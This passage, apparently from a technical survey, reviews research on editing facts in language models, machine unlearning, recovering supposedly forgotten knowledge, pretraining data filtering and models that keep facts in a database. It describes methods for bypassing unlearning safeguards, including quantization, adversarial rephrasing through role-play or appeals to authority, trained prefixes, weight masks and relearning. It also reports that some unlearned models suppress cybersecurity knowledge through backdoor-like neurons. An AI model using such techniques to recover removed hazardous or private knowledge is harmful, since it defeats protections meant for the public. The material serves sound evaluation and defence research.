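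Meng and colleagues had seen a match between tracing and editing because middle layers do well on both when results are averaged over many facts, but those averages reveal little about any individual fact. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, where knowing the location seems most useful, and tracing barely helped there either. They suggest that changing one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. They tested models of up to 6 billion weights on short English statements, so tracing could be more informative for larger models or other kinds of knowledge. Still, an operator can't treat a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored in the edited weights.

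### Whether the consequences follow

The ripple effects of an edit are the further changes it should bring about. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of tests covering logical consequences, other names for the subject, facts that should stay the same, and two-hop questions, which combine the edited fact with another one. It found that the leading editing methods of the time often failed to make consistent changes. A simple alternative, putting the new fact in the model's input without changing the weights, gave the best results. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models did worst on two-hop questions, and accuracy generally fell as the number of steps grew.

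*MQuAKE* (2023) tested such questions, for example who is married to a country's head of government after the office has changed hands. With every editing method except fine-tuning, GPT-J recalled the changed facts almost perfectly. Its accuracy on the multi-step questions, however, dropped well below that of the unedited model, and it fell further as more facts were edited at once. Performance improved considerably when the model wrote out each step, because it could then read the new fact from its context instead of combining two facts internally. Many current assistants write out their reasoning by default, so they may handle the consequences of an edit better than GPT-J did, but an operator would have to test this for each edit.

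### Realistic questions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested methods for editing facts in a model's weights on QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They used these methods to try to correct a model's wrong answers, then let the model answer freely. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods corrected 38.5% of the answers on average, compared with about 96% in earlier tests.

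The new questions were somewhat harder, but the main difference was in the marking. In the earlier tests, the software supplied the correct beginning of the answer at every step, so one wrong token couldn't lead to another. It also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. Yang and colleagues isolated this second effect on Llama-3-8b, using questions without instructions. The ROME-edited model's answers were right 95.4% of the time with the cut-off, but 47.8% when the model ended its answers itself. When asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated Röntgen's name over and over. Another correctly began its answer with "April 1st" but then added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd".

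Many failures therefore occurred because the model didn't stop properly, not because it failed to recall the new fact. The average also combines editors with very different results. ROME corrected 58.5% of the answers on Llama-2-7b-chat and 69.1% on Llama-3-8b. For an operator with one urgent error and no time to retrain, a quick edit that works more often than not may be worth trying, as long as someone checks the result.

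### Long series of edits

A deployed model would need continual corrections, and each new edit can damage earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one after another and found that neighbouring facts deteriorated steadily. ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to Llama-3-8b, ROME's success rate on realistic questions was 0.1% and MEMIT's was zero. Even when they gave MEMIT all 1,000 facts in a single batch, fewer than 30% of the answers were right. A long series of edits probably does damage partly because these editors estimate *C* from ordinary text, which gives the keys of earlier edits no special protection.

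Newer editors keep working through many more edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the most durable ones share a step called lifelong normalization, which rescales the calculation for each new edit using running statistics from earlier ones. Performance collapsed immediately without this step, and when it was used, early edits could even help later ones succeed. Ma and colleagues proved that the step, combined with a suitable penalty on large changes, limits the size of the updates and makes them overlap less and less. Lack of overlap is also why the edit in the two-number example did not affect the key (0, 1).

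*HiEdit* (2026) describes an editor that chooses different layers for different facts. In its examples from Llama-3-8b, both early and recent edits still worked after 20,000 consecutive edits, whereas competing editors often produced garbled text or lost earlier edits. The examples come from the zsRE benchmark, where Yang and colleagues found that average success fell from 95.6% under the old scoring method to 43.8% under realistic conditions. The examples show that a long series of edits no longer has to destroy a model, but not how often an ordinary user would get the corrected answer.

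### Corrections in a side memory

Some editing methods leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections beside them. SERAC, from 2022, keeps the corrections as text. When a question concerns one of them, a separate model receives the correction along with the question and answers it. SERAC was demonstrated with up to 75 edits. GRACE keeps a list of keys and replacement values next to one layer, and uses a replacement when the current input is close enough to a stored key. WISE trains an additional block of weights for the corrections. Operators can switch off any of these stores to get the old model back. They can also read the corrections in SERAC, but GRACE and WISE store theirs only as numbers.

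Yang and colleagues compared GRACE and WISE directly with editors that change the weights. On Llama-3-8b, with errors from QAEdit, they found:

| Editor | Where the correction goes | One edit, old marking | One edit, realistic marking | 1,000 edits in a row, realistic marking | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Main weights | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
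| MEMIT | Main weights | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | Main weights | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| WISE | Side memory | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | Side memory | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |

GRACE left the model's other answers unchanged, but its corrections almost never produced a correct answer under realistic conditions. Part of the problem was again the text the models added after a correct beginning. GRACE also had trouble recognizing the question. Putting task instructions before the question cut GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even under the lenient old marking, while ROME's fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%.

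A side memory thus moves the difficulty from changing the weights to deciding when a correction applies. *HoReN* (2026), which presents a newer editor of this type, notes that this decision gets harder as similar entries accumulate. Yang and colleagues left out editors that supply corrections as text in the model's input, so the poor scores of GRACE and WISE aren't evidence against readable stores. Those stores did best in RippleEdits, though a model may still fail to follow a correction in its input.

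### Whether the old fact is gone

After a successful edit, the model gives the new answer, but the old fact may still be in the weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They trained a single mask, a list of edited weights to set to zero, on 3,000 edits and applied it to edits it hadn't been trained on. On GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the weights in the edited layer made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of the unseen ROME edits and 74% of the unseen MEMIT edits. Results on two larger models were between 68% and 79%. The mask can't have supplied the old answers, because it only removes weights and its training didn't include those facts.

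Holmov and colleagues also studied how the edits work. An edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so heavily that the original fact no longer affects the output. When they applied the mask before editing, the success rate of edits fell from 98% to 38%, which supports this explanation. It would also help explain why the model doesn't apply the consequences of an edited fact, since the edit suppresses the original fact without revising what the rest of the network stores.

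In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered old facts from edited models without changing the weights again. They trained a prefix of 16 input vectors that steers an edited model back towards its original answers when placed before a question. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit. On average, the model's top prediction matched the original one for 80% of the unseen facts. Between 3% and 15% of the edits had never worked, so failed edits explain only a small part of this recovery. A prefix made of ordinary text, which someone could paste into a chat window, recovered 49%.

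Finding the prefix required access to the edited model's internals and a set of facts whose original answers were known, but someone who obtains a finished text prefix can use it without either. Overriding a wrong birth date may be enough for an operator who only wants the right one to appear. Some researchers have also proposed model editing as a way to remove private addresses, but an edit that only overrides the address doesn't remove it. Methods designed for unlearning have to meet a stricter test.

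If someone maliciously edits a model, the survival of the old fact may also let the operator undo the edit without a clean copy of the model. The edit may be detectable too, since *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one change made by ROME leaves a pattern in the weights that can identify the edited layer.

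## Experiments on removing knowledge from the weights

Researchers usually try to remove information such as a home address or the design of a weapon from a language model by training the model a little further. This form of machine unlearning takes far less compute than retraining from scratch.

In an early experiment, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Meta's Llama2-7b model forget the Harry Potter novels. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which tokens became more probable. They also replaced distinctive phrases in the books with generic ones. From both results, they estimated how a model that had never read the books would continue each passage, and they trained the original model on those continuations. The model became less likely to follow "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" and more likely to follow it with "law", while its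 scores on general tests stayed about the same. Eldan and Russinovich published the model and invited others to recover what it had forgotten. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) cite a team that did so in several ways, including simply changing the format of the questions.

### Three training objectives

Most later methods change the loss that training reduces. A language model's ordinary loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that text, so a low probability means a high loss.

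**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards on the forget set, changing the weights so that the loss rises. To protect other knowledge, operators usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. Deeb and Roger write the combined objective, called gradient difference, as

Loss = −L(forget) + α · L(retain)

where α sets how much the retained knowledge counts. The first term has no lower limit. If the model is to forget that Napoleon was born in 1769, every hundredfold cut in the probability of "1769" improves the objective by 4.6, however improbable the date already is. Training can therefore go on changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the date, at the expense of everything else those weights do.

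**Negative preference optimization** (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, weakens this pressure as forgetting proceeds. Its loss is

L(NPO) = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β) ]

Here *x* is a question and *y* is the answer to forget. The current model gives that answer probability *p*, and the original model gave it *p*₀. *E* is the average over the forget set, and β is a setting, often 0.1. When β is 0.1, the first hundredfold cut in the answer's probability lowers the loss by 4.1, but the sixth such cut lowers it by only 0.7, and the loss can't fall below zero. A variant called SimNPO simplifies the formula. Another, AltPO, also rewards the model for plausible alternative answers, so that it can produce one of them in place of the forgotten fact.

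**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) and acts on the hidden states in the middle of the network instead of the answers. In simplified form, its loss is

L(RMU) = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where *h* is the hidden state at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the original model's state for the same text, *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* is a number that sets its length. When the model reads text on the forbidden subject, the first term pushes its states towards meaningless values, which leaves the later layers little to work with. The second term keeps the states for other text where they were.

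A model can meet all three objectives by suppressing a fact without removing it from the network, either by making certain answers improbable or by scrambling certain hidden states.

### TOFU and WMDP

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which Maini and colleagues created in 2024, is one of the two benchmarks that dominate the field. It consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since no real text mentions these people, researchers can produce the ideal model for comparison with little compute by fine-tuning on only the remaining authors.

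TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the ideal one differ in how strongly they prefer right answers to wrong ones. A score near 1 means the test detected no difference. With two authors there are only 40 questions, so the test can easily miss a real difference. A second score, model utility, combines results on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

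WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests knowledge that models picked up from their main training text. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, which stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. After successful unlearning, a model should score about 25%, the result of guessing among four options, and do as well as before on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. However, a model that scores 25% on WMDP may still be able to explain the subject.

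### Retraining on some of the facts

A relearning test briefly trains a model that has undergone unlearning to see whether the removed knowledge comes back. In the simplest version, researchers retrain the model on part of the forget set, the data it was meant to forget, and count the steps until its accuracy recovers. Deeb and Roger point out that this count lacks a reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many steps a model that had really lost the knowledge would need.

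They therefore defined removal in terms of information. Suppose someone wants a model to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If *Y* is the right answer, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning procedure, the fact is gone when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. The condition means that the unlearned weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, if the right answer had been 1949.

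To estimate this, Deeb and Roger gathered facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They made Llama 3, in its version with 8 billion weights, unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts (628) and tested it on the remaining 157. If the fifth part came back, the model must have been hiding it, because the retraining text didn't contain it. They calculated

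recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, on all three collections of facts that the model had learned in pretraining: event years, school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Guessing also earns points, so a rate of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the facts survived. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would correspond to a score of about 62%, roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

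The result was different for facts that the model had learned just before the test. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on random birth years for random names and then had it unlearn them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of the birth years, as seems likely, those two methods came close to removing them. TOFU also uses facts that a model has only just learned, so success on it may be weak evidence that a method can remove an address learned in pretraining.

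Deeb and Roger checked whether their test can find knowledge known to be hidden. They taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the years had to still be in the model. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence of hiding, but the test could miss facts that are each hidden in a different place, so a low rate doesn't prove removal.

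### Whether the test puts the knowledge back

In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Feng, Xu and colleagues object to much of this evidence. They show that some evaluations add a good deal of new information to the model and so may re-teach the knowledge they are meant to recover. For example, if the retraining text gives Napoleon's dates, a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the dates were still in the weights before retraining. They also found that results vary greatly across tasks and that many tests rely on spurious correlations. Current tests may therefore make unlearning look either worse or better than it is. They propose that tests add as little information as possible and take account of the task in which the knowledge would matter.

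Re-teaching does not explain the results of the birth-year experiments, because retraining taught little to the model that had never seen the years. No such control exists for the pretraining facts, since Llama 3 had already read about the events, so the case against re-teaching depends on which facts were chosen. It is hard to see how a model could work out the founding year of one organization from the dates of unrelated events, but the WMDP questions are more closely related, and retraining on some may have helped the model answer others. Comparing the unlearned model with an original that went through the same retraining also accounts for any improvement from practice with multiple-choice questions.

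Other recovery tests avoid the objection because they involve no training at all.

### Storing the weights less precisely

Operators often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and the software rounds it to the nearest one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on unlearned models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. At full precision, models unlearned with methods that also protect their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit quantization, they kept 83%.

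Rounding the weights to lower precision can restore the forgotten knowledge because these unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the model. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has changed a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so rounding undoes the unlearning. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten text, so the knowledge must still have been in the unlearned weights. Even without an attacker, an operator could bring it back by accident by rounding the weights after the model had passed its tests at full precision.

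### Asking in a different way

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested whether questioning alone can recover knowledge that a model has been trained to forget. Microsoft Research drew attention to the study in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (November 2026). The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on TOFU and applied four fine-tuning methods to make it forget two of the authors described there. A second model then rephrased each of the 40 questions about them in eight styles, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, and kept revising the versions that failed. A third model scored how much of the right answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

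| Method | Forget quality | Replies counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |

By TOFU's own score, a model treated with SimNPO was practically indistinguishable from one that had never been trained on text about the two authors, yet three-quarters of its replies counted as leaks. The leak rate ranged from 45% to 95%, depending on the style of question.

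These percentages are probably too high. Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten of the judge's decisions, and three were wrong. One model replied that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored this 0.74, although the right answer was a florist and a game developer. In another case, the judge narrowly missed a real leak. Across all 1,280 replies, the judge's scores correlated strongly (0.92) with the number of words shared with the right answer, but a fluent made-up answer that repeats the wording of the question also shares many words with it.

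Some answers are also easy to guess. The study's leading example of recovery is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which can be guessed from his name. The study gives no leak rate for a model that was never trained on text about the authors, so nobody can tell how much of the 73% to 84% is recovered knowledge. Some of it clearly is, because one unlearned model reproduced, word for word, a statement from its training data that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, which nobody would guess.

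Gupta and colleagues also tested two methods that leave the weights unchanged and steer the model through its input. Both looked acceptable on the scores their inventors had used, but forget quality fell from 0.27 and 0.41 with two authors to forget to below 0.01 with twenty. Instructing a model to withhold facts evidently works less well for hundreds of facts than for a few.

Translation had much less effect than rephrasing. When Gupta and colleagues asked the questions in seven other languages without any tricks, 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They measured these leaks by shared words, which may miss a correct answer in another script. However, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested a different unlearning method on a multilingual version of TOFU and found that the verdict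 on whether the model had forgotten could change with the language of the question.

Scores based on shared words can also mislead in English. *ShadowBench* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model forget Elon Musk. The word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers collapsed after one pass through the forget set, but the model still identified Musk in indirect questions. It stopped identifying him only when its general abilities broke down as well.

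### Where the answer goes inside the model

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside unlearned models to see what had changed. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and used models that others had made public. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they examined 23 models that were supposed to have forgotten the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 questions. Accuracy on the standard test had fallen towards the level of guessing. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four options. In 14 of the 23 models, the right option still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

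The methods with the best test scores worked like a backdoor, a mechanism that stays inactive until a certain kind of input triggers it. The activity of certain feed-forward neurons rose to 20 to 100 times its previous level on cybersecurity text and stayed low on other text. This activity added noise that kept the model from calculating the answer correctly. RMU's loss favors such a mechanism because it is lowest when the model's internal states are meaningless on one subject and unchanged on others. With gradient ascent and NPO, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end.

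In some of the models, resetting a small group of altered neurons restored the lost answers, while resetting random neurons did almost nothing. Feng and colleagues' objection is somewhat persuasive here, because the reset values come from the original model and might carry knowledge with them. The comparison of probabilities avoids this problem, but a model may rank the right option first because the wrong ones sound implausible. Shone and Dunlap also did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack.

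### Knowledge holes

Unlearning can also remove too much. Eldan and Russinovich noted that their method might erase general facts about Harry Potter found in an encyclopedia, along with the text of the novels. They suggested training the model again on whatever it should have kept, which works only if the operator knows what is missing.

Standard tests may not reveal the damage that unlearning does to other knowledge. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko and colleagues (2025) used software to generate questions that the original model could answer, some close to the forgotten subject and some further from it. In the worst case, 98.7% of the unlearned model's replies were irrelevant or made no sense, although its scores on standard benchmarks barely fell. The software was searching for failures, so an ordinary user would encounter them far less often. Still, a test such as MMLU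 includes only a few questions per topic and can easily miss lost knowledge that those questions don't cover.

Heavy damage doesn't guarantee removal either. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep had dropped to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten event years. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a relearning test to 11 models that had unlearned WMDP material. The model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some models that regained little looked resistant only because they had stopped working properly on any subject. Before treating low recovery as a success, an operator should therefore check that the model can still learn and answer other things.

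One reason to remove more than the targeted fact is that related facts can reveal it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tested unlearning on facts from large encyclopedic datasets and found that the deleted fact could often be inferred from related facts left in the model, even when the model held them with low confidence. Deleting the related facts too would make the removal more thorough, but the model would lose more knowledge.

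### Newer methods

Some methods aim to resist retraining. RepNoise, from 2024, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger obtained a RepNoise model from its developers and tried many training settings, eventually matching the accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning. Such a defence may slow one way of retraining but fail against another, so a test with a single setting is weak evidence that it works.

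Methods published in 2026 go about it differently:

- PINT, from *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), trains a model so that its predictions no longer depend on the forgotten material. On TOFU, it gives plausible invented answers, much as a model retrained without the authors does. On Llama-3-70B, it brought accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions close to guessing, and MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. That is an impressive result for a model of this size, but the models that Shone and Dunlap examined had also come close to guessing on the same questions.
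- PARS, from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), starts from the observation that hidden states can keep knowledge that a model no longer expresses. During unlearning, it trains the model against a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the forgotten knowledge from those states. It did better than earlier methods under relearning, under prompts designed to get round safeguards, and when testers drew many answers to the same question.
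- ARIA, from *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), intervenes while the model is running. It splits the hidden states into simpler features and alters any state whose features suggest the forbidden subject. Neither adversarial prompts nor further fine-tuning substantially recovered the WMDP cybersecurity knowledge.

ARIA intervenes at run time, so anyone who has the weights can presumably get the knowledge back by leaving the intervention out. It therefore suits an operator who keeps the model on its own servers. It can also misfire, because one of the features it used responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

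PARS comes closest to removal because it works on the traces that reveal hidden knowledge. But a probe can find only what it is built to read, and someone with the weights can look for the knowledge in other ways. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that no standard benchmark yet tests unlearned models against an opponent who has the weights and adapts to the method used. Better results than earlier methods on fixed tests therefore don't show that a method would withstand a determined opponent.

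Even after successful unlearning, a model's behavior may reveal which information was removed. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reconstructed a large share of the questions in the forget set from the behavior of unlearned models, including models in which NPO had largely suppressed the answers. A question that names a person and a medical condition is itself sensitive. Making the model refuse a wider range of questions hides the individual targets better but makes the model less useful.

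### Keeping knowledge out of the training text

An operator can avoid these difficulties by never letting the model learn the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with models of 6.9 billion weights. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and compared them with models trained on the unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data did no worse on unrelated subjects.

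O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Retraining an unlearned model can be quick because it mostly recovers knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning. Someone with enough text and computing power could presumably still teach it to a filtered model.

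*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a classifier removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data before training. Accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, while useful abilities stayed intact. If the unfiltered model had scored 40% on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, the filtered model would have scored 35% and kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The classifier may have missed some of the material, and the model may have worked out some answers from ordinary chemistry and biology that nobody would want to filter.

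Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help a person who asks for an address to be deleted after a model has learned it. For dangerous subjects that an operator can name in advance, Shone and Dunlap suggest separating the material during training instead, so that the model learns it in weights the operator can later remove.

Models trained on filtered text could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the context, as a search tool might. An operator who filters the training text and then connects the model to a search engine or document store also has to control what that source returns.

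## Experiments with models that keep facts in a database

An operator may want a system to know a fact but also want the ability to correct or delete it later, rather than filter the subject out of the training text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) only partly allows this, because an ordinary model's weights usually store the fact too. After the operator corrects a document, the model may answer from either the corrected text or the old version in its weights.

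### When the text and the weights disagree

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) measured how often a model answers from the text in its context rather than from its weights. They chose 400 people, places and other entities, ranging from obscure to famous on Wikipedia, from YAGO, a public database of 109 million facts. They replaced all the facts about each entity with those of another entity of the same type, so that the new facts still fitted together. Paris, for example, could receive London's population, area and location. They then asked Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, 1,072 questions with the changed facts in its context.

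The model gave the changed answer 87.3% of the time. The rate was between 89.1% and 93.2% for the three less popular quarters of the entities, but 77.8% for the most popular quarter. Some wrong answers were real facts that the model had learned in training, and others matched neither the database nor reality. A different prompt might raise the overall rate, but the drop for popular entities would be expected if facts stored in the weights interfere with the use of the text, because models recall facts about those entities best. Correcting a document therefore usually works, but is least reliable for the facts that the model recalls best.

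Deletion is harder, because nothing in the context contradicts the weights. Without any documents, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights answered 16% to 27% of questions about obscure subjects from Mallen and colleagues' PopQA collection. Deleting documents would leave those answers in place, and presumably many more about well-known subjects.

### Earlier designs

Researchers had tried several ways of moving text out of the model. kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues published in 2020, keeps examples from the training text in a datastore. Before each token, it finds stored passages that resemble the current one and notes which token came next in each. It then mixes those tokens with the model's own prediction:

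p(next token) = λ · p(store) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

The setting λ determines how much weight the store's prediction gets relative to the model's own. Deleting an example from the store can change the store's prediction but leaves the model's own prediction the same.

RETRO, from 2022, also retrieves similar passages during training, so the model learns to use them. Zhao and colleagues credit this approach with reducing memorization, but the model is still trained to predict the facts in its text. SILO, from 2023, leaves legally risky sources out of training and puts them in the datastore, where an operator can delete them. SILO sorts whole sources, so a fact in a risky source still enters the weights if it also appears in a permitted one.

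### Training a model to look facts up

The limited memory language model (LMLM) that Zhao and colleagues designed separates individual facts from the text around them. (They first called it a "large memory" model.) The weights are supposed to learn how sentences work and that people have birthdays, while a database holds the birthdays themselves. To prepare the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, they went through three steps:

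1. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, marked the facts in a small sample of passages. It wrote each one as a triple of entity, relation and value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769.
2. A smaller model learned the format and helped to filter out bad lookups. GPT-4o could see the whole passage, so it sometimes inserted a lookup that a model writing from left to right would have had no reason to make.
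3. Another small model learned from the cleaned sample and marked the facts in the rest of the text.

This produced a database of 54.6 million triples about 9.5 million entities, and a training text with a lookup before each marked fact. The sentence about Napoleon reads, in effect, "Napoleon was born on [look up Napoleon, birth date: August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769."

The date now appears twice, and training treats the two copies differently. The loss is

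Loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all positions *t* outside *V*

where *xₜ* is the token at position *t*, and *V* contains the positions of the looked-up values and of the marker that closes each lookup. The model therefore gets no training in predicting the copy inside the brackets. It does train on the copy after them, but it can get that one right by repeating the date it has just read. Storing the date in the weights would gain it very little.

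Once trained, the model looks up a fact while writing by producing a marker followed by an entity and a relation. The software turns this query into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of the stored triples. It inserts the value of the closest match if the similarity is at least 0.6, where identical texts score 1, and otherwise inserts "unknown". This inexact matching lets the model find an entry for "birth date" when its query uses "date of birth". It can also return an entry about something else, which matters when an operator deletes the right one.

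### How well LMLM works

Zhao and colleagues trained LMLM models with 124 to 382 million weights, and ordinary models of the same sizes on the same text without lookups. They compared them on FactScore, the share of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. The largest LMLM scored 31.9% and its ordinary counterpart 14.0%. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0%, but this comparison favors LMLM, which learned only from Wikipedia and used a database made from it. LMLM and the ordinary models scored nearly the same on general language tests.

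Triples hold less information than the text they come from. On T-REx, which asks a model to complete short factual statements, an LMLM with 355 million weights got 58.7% right. An ordinary GPT-2 model of the same size got 75.8% when a simple RAG system supplied Wikipedia passages. LMLM scored higher on biographies, 23.9% to 20.1%, possibly because irrelevant passages easily distract such small models.

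To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues taught a model with 1 billion weights to look up facts about the invented authors in TOFU, then deleted the database entries on ten of them (5%). TOFU's statistical test didn't detect a difference between this model and one trained without those authors, and the model's other scores stayed the same. Negative preference optimization, the strongest unlearning method in the comparison, reduced the model's usefulness. Deleting the entries required no further training or access to the retain set.

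This test was favourable because the model had no earlier training on the invented authors, so its weights held no older copy of the facts about them. The experiment also assumed that the database covered everything about them. The result shows that an operator can add facts to a system and later remove them, but not that an operator can remove facts a model learned in ordinary training.

The training curves offer more direct evidence about what the weights store. The loss on the looked-up values fell quickly during ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts, a sign that the model was memorizing them. When the values were masked, the loss stayed high throughout training. Measuring the loss can reveal knowledge even when the model answers incorrectly.

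### Queries that nobody can read

LMLM can look up only what fits into a triple, and it has to write its query in words. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. The model marks the place where it needs a fact, and the software uses the model's hidden state at that marker as the query. The stored values are still readable text, each linked to its source document, but the key to each value is a list of numbers.

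To make queries match the right keys, training pairs every fact with a question that it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" In simplified form, it adds the loss

Loss(f) = −log [ exp(f·q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ/τ) ]

Here *f* is the hidden state at the fact's marker, *q* is the hidden state for the matching question, and the *qₖ* are the hidden states for all the questions in the same batch. The product *f·q* measures similarity. With τ set to 0.07, a question with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 73 times as much as one with 0.6, so the loss is low only when the fact is much closer to its own question than to the others in the batch.

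Feldman and colleagues built a store of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, while an improved version of LMLM had 145 million from the same text. Co-LMLM, with 360 million weights, answered 21.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. The improved LMLM answered 5.6% and an ordinary model 0.3%. A version of Co-LMLM also trained on general web text reached 21.7%, above the published score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model. But the test is meant to measure the facts stored in a model's weights, so the result mostly shows the value of a large external store.

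However, Co-LMLM's lookups are harder to audit than an LMLM's. An LMLM's log might record a query for Napoleon's birth date and a result giving Joseph's, so a reviewer can see what went wrong. Co-LMLM's log includes the result but no query in words. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, Co-LMLM retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then details of a photographic magazine. Feldman and colleagues could only infer from these results that the search had focused on the word "photo".

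Most of Co-LMLM's errors occur in this unreadable step. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, the model got 45 wrong. In 32 of these, a lookup failed to return the answer, in 12 the model didn't look up the right thing, and in one it misused a correct result.

Keeping the queries readable lowered accuracy and made them slower to form. Feldman and colleagues trained another version that wrote out a full question before each lookup. It scored 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 21.7% for the version with unreadable queries, and took 13 times as long to form a query. On PopQA the score fell less, from 50.6% to 43.2%. An operator could probably accept this tradeoff for some uses, such as a medical system whose answers a person has to check.

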